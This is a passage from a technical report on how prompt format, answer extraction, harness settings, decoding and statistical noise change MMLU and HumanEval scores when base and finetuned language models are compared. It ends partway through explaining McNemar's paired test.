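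Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters gave the highest scores but also the strongest bias toward certain letters or positions. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore recommend showing the model all the options and then comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, adjusted for length. The Harness had abandoned a similar method the year before. They admit that their method does not make rankings fully stable.

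Even a space can change the score. Many models have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front of it, and the software can look up either one after "Answer:". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two choices in 15 models. Every model scored higher with the space, by up to 2.5 points. Using the space also moved Qwen 2.5 72B into first place, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which led with the other token.

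A difference this small can decide whether finetuning seems to have helped. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B scored 1.2 points above its base model when the software used the token without the space, and 0.2 points below it when the software used the token with the space. *Mind the Gap* reports that the choice of token no longer made a significant difference when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering.

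### Paraphrased questions

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of almost every question in MMLU and five other benchmarks, leaving the answer options unchanged. They then tested 34 models on the original questions and on random mixtures of originals and paraphrases.

On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the mixtures, 5 did about as well as before and 1 did better. The models' ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

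This is less reassuring for finetuning research because the models' MMLU scores ranged from 23% to 81%, and models that far apart can all lose a few points without changing rank. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and with a tau of 0.9, about 28 of those pairs could swap order. These would mostly be pairs with similar scores, which finetuning papers tend to compare.

The cause of the drop is also uncertain. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models have memorized the original wording of some older benchmarks. But GPT-4o mini may also have made some questions less clear when it paraphrased them, and the team checked the paraphrases only by looking at how models responded.

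### Finding the answer in a written response

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) examined how reliably software extracts a model's choice from its response. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues ran eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion weights on MMLU-Redux, the 5,700 questions that Gema and colleagues had checked for errors. One extraction method searched the responses for fixed text patterns, and another used xFinder, a language model finetuned to extract answers. The table gives the average results for four kinds of prompt.

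| Prompt | Accuracy by text patterns (%) | Accuracy by xFinder (%) | Responses in which the patterns found no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 57.8 | 59.7 | 5.5 |
| Request to reason step by step | 57.6 | 60.3 | 8.2 |
| Required answer format | 57.7 | 58.0 | 0.6 |
| Five solved examples | 60.3 | 60.7 | 0.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy by 2.3 points over a required answer format when xFinder extracts the answers, but seems to bring no benefit when text patterns are used instead. A finetuning method that teaches models to reason at length could therefore look useless if the software often fails to find their answers. With xFinder, the gain from reasoning was 3.6 points in science and mathematics and zero in the humanities.

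Four people read 1,000 of the responses to see which method was more accurate. When the prompt required a format, both methods agreed with the readers almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.98). When the models reasoned first, agreement fell to 0.84 for text patterns and 0.90 for the larger version of xFinder.

xFinder has a weakness of its own, which is that it tends to find an answer even where there is none. Molfese and colleagues used another model to alter 1,000 responses so that the reasoning supported one option and the last line named a different one. Human readers treat such responses as invalid, but the larger xFinder did so in only 1.9% of cases.

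### Averaging by subject or by question

Two researchers with identical answers can still report different scores, because there are two common ways to average them. The micro average is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The macro average is the mean of the 57 subject scores, so every subject counts equally:

micro = total correct answers / total questions

macro = (sum of the subjects' accuracies) / 57

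Professional law, for example, has about 1,500 of the 14,042 test questions. Finetuning that raised only a model's law score, by 10 points, would raise its micro average by about 1.1 points but its macro average by only about 0.2.

The two averages are usually close. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* gives a micro average of 65.6%, and the model's catalog page gives a macro average of 66.7% from Meta's own evaluation. For the largest model, with 405 billion weights, the figures are 85.4% and 85.2%. But the 1.1-point difference for the 8B model is as large as many reported gains from finetuning.

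### How finetuning changes the form of an answer

A base model prompted with five solved questions is likely to continue with an answer letter. Finetuning on conversations can make it start with a phrase like "Sure" or repeat part of the question instead. The probabilities of the letters at the start of the response then poorly predict the answer the model would give.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this problem in *My Answer is C*. They asked six instruction-tuned models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. For each question, they compared the most probable letter at the start of the response with the option the model chose in its written answer. Another finetuned language model judged which option that was.

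| Model | Questions where the two choices differ (%) | Accuracy by first letter (%) | Accuracy by written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

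Scoring by first letters underrated the smaller Llama models most. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 led Llama 2 7B Chat by 12.6 points when scored on written answers and by 18.3 points when scored on first letters, so almost a third of the 18.3-point gap came from the scoring method.

Scoring a model by its written answers can also be misleading. Llama 2 7B Chat failed the whole Moral Scenarios subject because its safety training led it to refuse every question, so its score there doesn't measure what it knows.

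*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger difference for the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% by first letters and 50.8% by written answers. The model usually starts its response with "Answer:", so the letter comes later. Its written answers also changed less often than its first-letter choices when the researchers reordered the options or added typing errors to the question.

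Newer models have the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 63.1% when the software compared only the four answer letters, but 6.4% when the correct letter had to be the most probable of all tokens. A letter was the most probable first token on only 9.5% of the questions, but about two-thirds of those letters were correct. The low score therefore mainly reflects how the model tends to begin a response.

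Cappelletti and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to start the model's response with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and compare the letters after it. This raised the MMLU scores of all eight models by 0.2 to 38.2 points, with the largest gain for Gemma 2 9B, from 33.9% to 72.1%. Instructing the model in the prompt to answer with only a letter worked almost as well for Gemma 2 9B (70.2%), but it lowered Mistral Nemo 12B's score from 65.1% to 58.1%.

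A researcher who had seen only the 33.9% score might have concluded that finetuning had destroyed most of Gemma's knowledge. Tests for forgetting have to allow for the possibility that a score fell for another reason. When LLaMA-7B's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing after training on Luo and colleagues' five writing tasks, the model may have lost knowledge, the tendency to answer with a letter, or both.

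Finetuning can also raise a score by teaching a model how to answer multiple-choice questions. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 base and instruction-tuned models on ten datasets, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They turned each answer option into a statement and checked whether the model assigned the highest probability to the true one. They also asked the models the questions in the usual way.

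Instruction-tuned models were better than base models at answering the questions, but only slightly better at ranking the statements. Bondielli and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining. But the evidence is indirect. Accuracy on the statements rose only slowly even with model size, so the method may be bad at detecting knowledge.

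### With and without a chat template

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every stage of training after pretraining relies on a chat template. A plain MMLU prompt therefore suits a base model, while a prompt in a chat template resembles what its finetuned version saw in training. Giving both models the same prompt may put one at a disadvantage, but if each gets the prompt that suits it, the difference in scores reflects both the finetuning and the change of prompt.

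The instructions in a prompt can cause the same difficulty. Lunardi and colleagues told every model to reply with only the number of the right option. The instruction-tuned Mistral Nemo scored 57% on MMLU, and its base model scored 23%. Much weaker models also scored 23%, and their results on the other five benchmarks were nearly identical to the base model's, probably because all of these models gave the same number every time. Most of the 34-point gap between the two Mistral models may therefore come from the tuned model's ability to follow the instruction.

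Published MMLU scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differ by at least 4.7 percentage points. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, reports 69.4% with five examples and 73.0% with step-by-step reasoning and no examples. Feinn (2024), in *Challenges in Reproducing LLM Evaluation Results*, tried to reproduce the 73.0% and got no higher than 68.3%. The documentation for vLLM, software that runs language models, gives another result on its *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* page. The table lists these scores with those from the studies above.

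| Source | Setup | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | Instruction to reply with a number, no examples | 54 |
| Feinn | Chat template, no examples, written answer | 61.0 |
| Cappelletti and colleagues | Chat template, no examples, letters compared | 63.1 |
| Feinn | Original prompt without chat template, no examples | 68.3 |
| Cappelletti and colleagues | As above with chat template, plus a fixed opening phrase | 68.4 |
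| vLLM | Chat template, five examples as earlier turns of the conversation | 68.7 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Five examples, written letter | 69.4 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | No examples, reasoning before the answer | 73.0 |

(Lunardi and colleagues included some questions from outside the test set, which may explain a small part of their lower figure.)

Meta reports a score of 66.7% for the base model, from comparing answer letters after five examples. Depending on which row of the table is compared with that score, instruction tuning appears to lower it by almost 13 points or raise it by 6. Meta's own figures show a gain of 2.7 points with five examples or 6.3 points with reasoning. The larger gain is partly because the instruction-tuned model was allowed to reason and the base model was not.

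The table does not isolate the effect of the chat template. Feinn's score was 7.3 points lower with the template, but Feinn also changed the prompt wording and the scoring method. The 68.7% from vLLM shows that a model can score well with a template, but *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the template lowered accuracy for all six models in its experiments, usually by a lot.

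A template can also change the size of a difference without changing its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking, a different task from MMLU. At every size, the instruction-tuned model agreed with the ranking more than its base model did, with both plain prompts and the template. But the template greatly increased the measured strength of two instruction-tuned models' preference for the higher-ranked option.

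Even with the template, the prompt may not suit the model. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticizes the chat version of MMLU-Pro in the Harness because it adds "Let's think step by step" in a place that doesn't fit the format of current chat models. Qwen 3 models learn to reason between special markers, and the Harness prompt prevents them from doing so. A researcher who finetuned Qwen 3 to reason better could therefore miss some of the improvement by testing it with this prompt.

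## How much does a HumanEval score depend on how the test is run?

A HumanEval score depends partly on the harness, the software that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the results. The harness has to extract a whole program from the model's output, whereas an MMLU answer is a single letter. If the harness cuts the code short or leaves stray text in it, a correct solution fails the tests. Finetuning changes how a model formats its answers, so these failures seldom affect a base model and its finetuned version equally.

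### One problem, step by step

One of the easiest HumanEval problems asks for a function, `incr_list`, that adds 1 to every number in a list. The largest Codex model solved it in about 90% of attempts. The solution needs only one line after the signature and docstring:

```
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The harness first builds the prompt. The signature and docstring alone suit a base model, which continues them as it would an unfinished file. Instruction-tuned models are usually trained to respond to requests, so many researchers add a line such as "Complete the following Python code", and some also apply a chat template. A base model may continue such a request with prose instead of code.

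The model then generates text up to a maximum number of tokens. A low maximum penalizes models finetuned to explain or reason before they write code, because they may reach the limit before finishing the function.

A stopping rule determines where the function ends. Base models learn from files that contain many functions, so after finishing the requested function they often write another one or a command that prints a result. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped Codex as soon as it began an unindented line with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or `#`. Code inside a function is indented, so such a line shows that the function is over. Without a stopping rule, a model may write until it reaches the token limit and break off mid-line, and Python then rejects the whole file. But the rule also removes any helper function that follows the main one, which penalizes models finetuned on code that uses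 many small functions.

Next, the harness has to find the code in the response. Instruction-tuned models tend to surround it with explanation and code fences, which are lines of three backticks that mark the text between them as code. They also often repeat the function signature. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models*, handled this by adding the response to the prompt, removing any fences, and using Python's syntax to pick out the function.

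Finally, the harness runs the complete function against the tests under a time limit. The limit is necessary because some programs never finish, but it also fails correct programs that are too slow. A program close to the limit may pass on one computer and fail on a busier one.

### How a correct function can fail

Suppose an instruction-tuned model responds to the `incr_list` problem with "Here is the function:" followed by the complete function, including its signature, in a fenced code block. The function is correct, but most of the following ways of adding the response to the prompt make it fail the tests.

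| What the harness adds to the prompt | What Python finds after the docstring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole response | An English sentence | Syntax error |
| The response up to the first line starting with `def` | The sentence and a fence, but no code | Syntax error |
| The code between the fences, indented to fit under the signature | A second `incr_list` inside the first, which never calls it | Returns nothing and fails the tests |
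| The last line of the function, without its indentation | A `return` outside any function | Syntax error |
| The code between the fences, unchanged | A second definition, which replaces the first | Passes |

Chen and colleagues' rule is to stop at `def`. It works for Codex, but here it removes the entire answer. A base model that writes only the indented `return` line would pass under that rule but fail in a harness that accepts only code between fences.

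Finetuning can unintentionally change how a model formats its answers. If the solutions in the finetuning data are wrapped in code fences, the model is likely to write fences too, and its programs then fail in a harness that runs the raw output.

An extraction rule that works for one group of models may not work for another. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tests translation between programming languages, one simple rule failed on the outputs of four models not specially trained for code. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates the effect of extraction, though on mathematics problems. It scored the same saved Qwen3-8B answers with three extraction rules and got 90.4%, 87.9% and 54.6%.

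### One model, different scores

Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, converted Qwen3.5 models into diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over many steps instead of writing strictly from left to right. To check their evaluation harness, they rescored four existing diffusion models and compared the results with the developers' figures. The median difference over 18 comparisons was about two points, but the HumanEval scores for Dream-7B differed widely.

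| Benchmark | Published score (%) | Xue and colleagues (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.5 | 71.5 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.2 | 74.9 | −2.3 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 56.2 | 55.4 | −0.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.9 | 44.5 | −13.4 |

The HumanEval scores differ by 22 problems. Dream-7B's developers generated 512 tokens with some randomness, did not cut the output at stopping markers, and used a separate program to clean up the code. Xue and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, always filled in the blank the model was most confident about, and treated every model the same way. They did not measure how much each choice contributed to the difference.

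*Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) suggests that extracting the code from a model's output matters most. It scored Dream-7B's raw output on HumanEval and got a result about 8% below the published one. The model sometimes put code fences around its program, which made the program fail. Extracting the function reduced the difference to less than 2%. LLaDA, the study's other diffusion model, didn't need this correction, so scoring raw output would have put only Dream-7B at a disadvantage.

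A difference of this size can change whether further training appears to help or hurt a model. Dream-7B's developers made it by further training Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 55.5% in Xue and colleagues' harness. Dream-7B scored 11 points lower than that in the same harness, but its published score is 2.4 points higher.

Leaving out the stopping rule can also distort a comparison. Shu and colleagues used no stopping markers when they tested Dream-7B and its instruction-tuned version on MBPP. With one common decoding method, the base model scored 13.8% and the instruction-tuned version 55.0%. They warn that the base model may have lost points because it often fails to stop after finishing the task. In Xue and colleagues' harness, the same base model scored 55.4%. The two harnesses differ in other ways too, but most of the apparent 41-point gain from instruction tuning probably comes from the tuned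 model's ability to stop.

Scores for ordinary language models vary as well. Ahmad and colleagues' comparison lists HumanEval scores of 88.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and 69.5% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) reports 77.4% and 62.2% for the same models, which means they solved 18 and 12 fewer problems. Zi and colleagues had the models write the function's body directly after its signature, which may not suit instruction-tuned models. In *Can't reproduce the results on Humaneval*, Hugging Face user JingyaoLi describes getting 22% and 25% for the instruction-tuned Code Llama 7B with two different prompts, compared with a reported 35%.

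### Errors in the scorer

Even when the harness extracts the code correctly, it may run the tests incorrectly. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier comparison of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions finetuned by reinforcement learning. The comparison used HumanEval and 257 MBPP problems, 421 in total.

HumanEval's tests are mostly assert statements, which compare a function's output with the right answer. The earlier study's scorer split these statements into parts, but it failed to do so for eleven HumanEval problems and gave every answer to them zero. Fetanat wrote a new scorer that runs the original tests as they are, and the scores on the 421 problems rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The largest increase, for the original Qwen model with 128 attempts per problem, equals eleven of the 421 problems, so the model had evidently solved all eleven. On HumanEval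 alone, the error would have lowered its score by 6.7 points.

The error also narrowed the gap between models, because models that could solve more of the ignored problems lost more points. With one attempt per problem, the new scorer added 2.0 points to the original model's score and 0.6 to the weaker finetuned version's.

An older scorer from the same project could make the opposite mistake and pass wrong programs. HumanEval puts each problem's tests inside a function named `check`, which does nothing until another line calls it. The old scorer could define `check` without calling it, so a wrong program could pass if it finished without an error. Fetanat's scorer requires an explicit success signal after the last test. In Fetanat's own checks, this scorer accepted all 421 reference solutions and rejected deliberately bad programs, such as ones that returned nothing or were written to fake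 the success signal.

### The wording of the prompt

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 prompts. The prompts combined three output formats (free-form, JSON or XML), three roles (none, a developer, or a senior developer with 15 years' experience) and three levels of urgency (none, a request for care, or an emergency that threatened the developer's job).

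| Model | No added instructions (%) | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 70.1 | 84.8 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 75.0 | 87.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2 | 83.5 | 90.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 90.9 | 6.1 |
| o3-mini | 59.8 | 59.8 | 91.5 | 31.7 |

As with MMLU, giving every model the same prompt does not make the comparison reliable, because the gaps between models change with the prompt. GPT-4o led GPT-4o-mini by 11.6 points when the prompt told the model to act as a senior developer, take care and answer in JSON. The lead was 0.6 points when the prompt kept the senior developer role but described an emergency and asked for XML. With no added instructions, o3-mini came last of the five models, but its best score with any prompt was higher than any other model's.

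The range for o3-mini depends heavily on a single prompt. The model scored 59.8% with no added instructions and between 77% and 92% with the other 26 prompts. Without the 59.8% result, its range would be about 15 points, similar to GPT-4o-mini's.

Formatting may explain much of the remaining 17 points. The bare prompt apparently contained only the text of the problem. The harness searched free-form answers for code fences and then for a function definition, so it could have missed a response that contained only the function's body. o3-mini averaged about 88% when the prompt required JSON or XML, which sets both where the model puts the code and where the harness looks for it. However, adding only a role or a note of urgency also helped, and Jadhav and colleagues do not report how many of o3-mini's failures were extraction errors.

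The token limit is a less likely cause. Under every prompt, the model had 4,096 tokens for its hidden reasoning and answer, so the limit could explain the low score only if the bare prompt made it reason much longer. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that o3-mini benefits from a required format because of its hidden reasoning, but the model reasons under all 27 prompts, so this does not explain why it did so badly with just one.

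Structured formats can cause extraction errors too. JSON represents a line break inside a string as `\n`. Models sometimes add a second backslash, so the harness fails to restore the line break. Jadhav and colleagues found that almost every program with this error failed until they corrected for it.

The amount of detail in the problem description also affects the score. Zi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a very detailed description of each HumanEval problem and had another model shorten it to various lengths. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct.

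| Description | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|
| None (signature only) | 28.0 |
| Up to 50 words | 79.9 |
| Up to 100 words | 86.0 |
| Up to 200 words | 92.1 |
| Full detailed version | 86.0 |
| Original docstring | 86.6 |

The model solved nine more problems with the 200-word descriptions than with the original docstrings. GPT-4.1 had seen the reference solutions when it wrote the descriptions, so some of them may have given away part of the method. But the results also suggest that some failures on the original test come from brief descriptions rather than a lack of programming skill.

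MBPP is even more sensitive to missing information because its prompts do not give the function name that the tests call. Fetanat added the name and generated new answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. HumanEval does not have this problem because its prompts include the function signature.

Prompt format can also change which of two closely related models seems better. Xue and colleagues compared versions of their 9B model after 50 billion and 100 billion tokens of training. The version with more training scored 1.8 points higher with MBPP's usual prompt format, but 1.2 points lower when they marked the code with an ordinary code fence.

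### Greedy decoding and sampling

A harness also has to specify how the model chooses each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has adjusted them. If a token has probability *p*, temperature *T* changes it to

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.8 they become about 65%, 28% and 7%, and at 0.2 the first token gets 97%. Low temperatures therefore give results close to greedy decoding.

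The best temperature depends on the metric. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. With 100 attempts, variety helps because only one program has to work.

Temperature can favor one finetuned model over another because finetuning can change how much probability a model gives its top choice for each token. Suppose two models write the same correct 50-token function under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the first has a 1% chance per token of making a mistake that ruins the program, and the second has a 0.2% chance. The first then succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50) and the second about 90% (0.998^50). Finetuning that only increased the probability of a model's top choices could thus raise its sampled pass@1 by about 30 points without changing its greedy score.

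To allow for differences between models, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a rival model, at three temperatures and reported its best result. This is fairer than using a temperature that suits only one model, but choosing the best result on the test itself makes the score slightly too high.

Greedy decoding makes scores easier to reproduce, though Fetanat notes that even greedy output can change with hardware and numerical precision. However, it gives only one pass-or-fail result per problem, which doesn't show how reliably the model solves that problem. The largest Codex model, for example, solved three HumanEval problems in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of its attempts.

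For diffusion models, settings intended to save time can also change which model scores higher. Shu and colleagues tested Dream-7B with and without a cache, which reuses earlier calculations instead of updating them at every step. Without a cache, the instruction-tuned version scored 54.3% on HumanEval, against 48.2% for the base model. With one type of cache, the base model scored slightly higher, at 57.3% against 56.7%.

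### Counting failures by cause

Researchers can detect many of these problems if they save every response and sort the failures by cause before comparing scores:

- The harness found no code.
- Python could not parse the code.
- The model reached the token limit before finishing.
- The function was missing or had the wrong name.
- The program exceeded the time limit.
- The program ran but gave a wrong result.

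Wrong results usually reflect a lack of programming ability. Other failures may also come from the model, but if they are much more common in one model than in another, the test harness may be causing them.

Fetanat's study shows how informative such a count can be. One of the two models finetuned by reinforcement learning was rewarded when its code passed tests, and the other when a language model judged its code correct. Fetanat generated new answers with the released models and counted how many of them Python could parse. The last column of the table is the pass rate divided by the share of answers that parsed.

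| Model | Parsed, original answers (%) | Parsed, new answers (%) | Passed tests, new answers (%) | Passed, among new answers that parsed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.6 | 99.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Finetuned with test rewards | 99.6 | 37.0 | 12.4 | 33.5 |
| Finetuned with judge rewards | 99.6 | 33.1 | 11.4 | 34.5 |

By pass rate alone, reinforcement learning seems to have destroyed most of the model's programming ability. But all three models did about equally well when their code parsed, so almost the entire gap comes from code that Python could not read. (This does not prove that they are equally able, because the finetuned models' readable answers may have been mostly to easier problems.)

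Fetanat then found that 98.6% of the unreadable programs from the model finetuned with judge rewards had an extra or mismatched closing bracket. Only one of that model's 36,051 unreadable programs looked as if the token limit had cut it off. A different extraction rule, which accepted a response if any of its fenced blocks parsed, raised the share of readable answers by only 0.02 points. Extraction and the token limit are therefore unlikely causes, but others remain possible, such as damaged model files or a changed chat template. Nearly all the original answers had parsed, so the low scores are probably weak evidence of what reinforcement learning did to the models.

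## How large must a difference be before it counts?

Even when the harness works correctly, a score depends partly on chance. Suppose one finetuned model solves 100 of the 164 HumanEval problems and another solves 108. The second may be better at programming, or the gap may be due to chance. Statistical methods can be used to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

### The standard error of a score

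The chance error in a HumanEval score is several times larger than the 0.61 points that one problem is worth. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) estimates this error by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The model would answer some share *p* of that supply correctly, and its benchmark score estimates *p*.

Each question adds 1 to the total with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

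p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent questions add up, so the total over N questions has a variance of Np(1 − p). Dividing the total by N to get a score divides the variance by N². The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error is √(0.25/164), or 3.9 points, for a score of 50% on HumanEval and 0.4 points for a score of 65% on MMLU. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. A HumanEval score of 50% is therefore consistent with a true value between about 42% and 58%, and an MMLU score of 65% with one between 64.2% and 65.8%.

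A gap between two scores contains the chance errors of both. If two models answer different questions, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 times that of one score, or 5.5 points on HumanEval. Researchers usually call a gap significant if there is less than a 5% chance that two equally good models would differ by at least that much. That requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which is 11 points (18 problems) on HumanEval and 1.1 points on MMLU.

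### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two causes of the chance error. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently on different tries. By the law of total variance, the two add up exactly:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

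If a model solves problem *i* with probability pᵢ and its average over all problems is *p*, this becomes

p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The table shows three invented models that all have a true score of 50%.

| Chance of solving each problem | Data variance | Prediction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half of them, 0% on the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% on half of them, 10% on the rest | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
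| 50% on all of them | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With one program per problem, all three models have the same standard error of 3.9 points. Averaging the results of K programs per problem divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance unchanged. With ten programs per problem, the first model's standard error would stay at 3.9 points, and the other two would fall to 3.2 and 1.2 points.

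Extra attempts therefore stop being useful once the prediction variance is small compared with the data variance. In Miller's example, a model's chances of success on the questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Some papers run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores as the error. This leaves out data noise, because every run uses the same questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Repeated runs would show no spread, but the two-question difference could easily disappear with a different set of 100 questions.

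Lowering the temperature also makes repeated runs more alike, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time may always solve it under greedy decoding, and one that solves it 40% of the time may never do so. Prediction noise then turns into data noise, which averaging can't remove. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

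As Fetanat pointed out, even greedy decoding may not make the runs identical. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each experiment 30 times on six tasks, including HumanEval. When they tested different temperatures for some combinations of task and prompting strategy, scores varied about as much from run to run at a temperature of zero as at 0.7. Many of these strategies involve long chains of calls to a model, so a HumanEval answer from a single call probably varies less. One cause of the variation is that computers round after each addition. The result therefore depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware or the other requests the computer is processing.

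### Why it helps to use the same questions

Finetuning papers nearly always test their models on the same questions, which makes the chance error of a gap smaller than the calculation above suggests. If the test happens to contain many hard problems, both scores fall and the gap changes little. A paired comparison takes this into account by computing the difference between the models on each question. The variance of the difference is

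Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. If both scores have the same standard error and the correlation between the models' results is *r*, the standard error of the gap is the standard error of one score times √(2(1 − r)). With no correlation, this factor is 1.41. It is 1 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9.

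Wang measured the noise in practice by comparing every pair of models with available question-by-question results, more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error was close to the standard error of a single score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. A simple statistical model explains this. Suppose that both language models have the same chance of solving any given question, and that most questions are either very easy or very hard for them. If these chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, the paired variance is exactly p(1 − p), the same as the variance of a single score.

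The table gives Wang's approximate figures for HumanEval, for typical pairs of models that score about 50%.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one program per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many programs averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one program per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many programs averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging work well together because they reduce different kinds of noise. Pairing cancels much of the data noise, since both models face the same hard problems, but it can't cancel prediction noise, since each model samples its own answers. Wang found that prediction noise is usually most of the noise left after pairing, and averaging can reduce it.

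The benefit can be even greater for closely related models, such as two finetuned from the same starting point. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. With one attempt per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints (copies saved during training) raised it to 3.5. The study's companion site, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), lists the typical paired standard error on this benchmark as 1.9 points with one attempt per task and 0.22 points with the prediction noise removed.

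Ahmad and colleagues' finetuned Llama-3.1-8B solved 15 more HumanEval problems than Meta's version. This gap falls just short of significance in an unpaired test (1.9 standard errors), but it would be significant in a paired test if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 50 problems, which is likely for models with the same base.

### When averaging does not help

Averaging doesn't reduce data noise, so it helps little when a model nearly always gives the same answer. For example, an MMLU score based on comparing the probabilities of the answer letters has almost no prediction noise to remove. For such tests, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability of the correct letter instead of marking it right or wrong. This reduces the variance, but it works only if the model starts its response with a letter, which many instruction-tuned models don't.

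Even a precise average can measure the wrong thing. Wang describes one model that solves each problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a user can check programs automatically and keep trying, the first model will eventually solve every problem, while the second will still solve only half. Finetuning can make a model's answers more uniform, which may raise pass@1 but lower pass@k.

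With enough attempts, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance, averaging over many attempts will eventually show that the second is better, but it won't show whether one point matters to a user.

### A paired test, step by step

The two models from the start of this section solved 100 and 108 problems. Suppose that their results overlap like this:

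| | Second model passes | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| First model passes | 88 | 12 |
| First model fails | 20 | 44 |

The models agree on 132 problems, which add nothing to the gap. They disagree on 32, of which 12 favor the first model and 20 favor the second. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, from 1947, compares the actual split with this expectation. With *b* and *c* as the two numbers of disagreements, it computes

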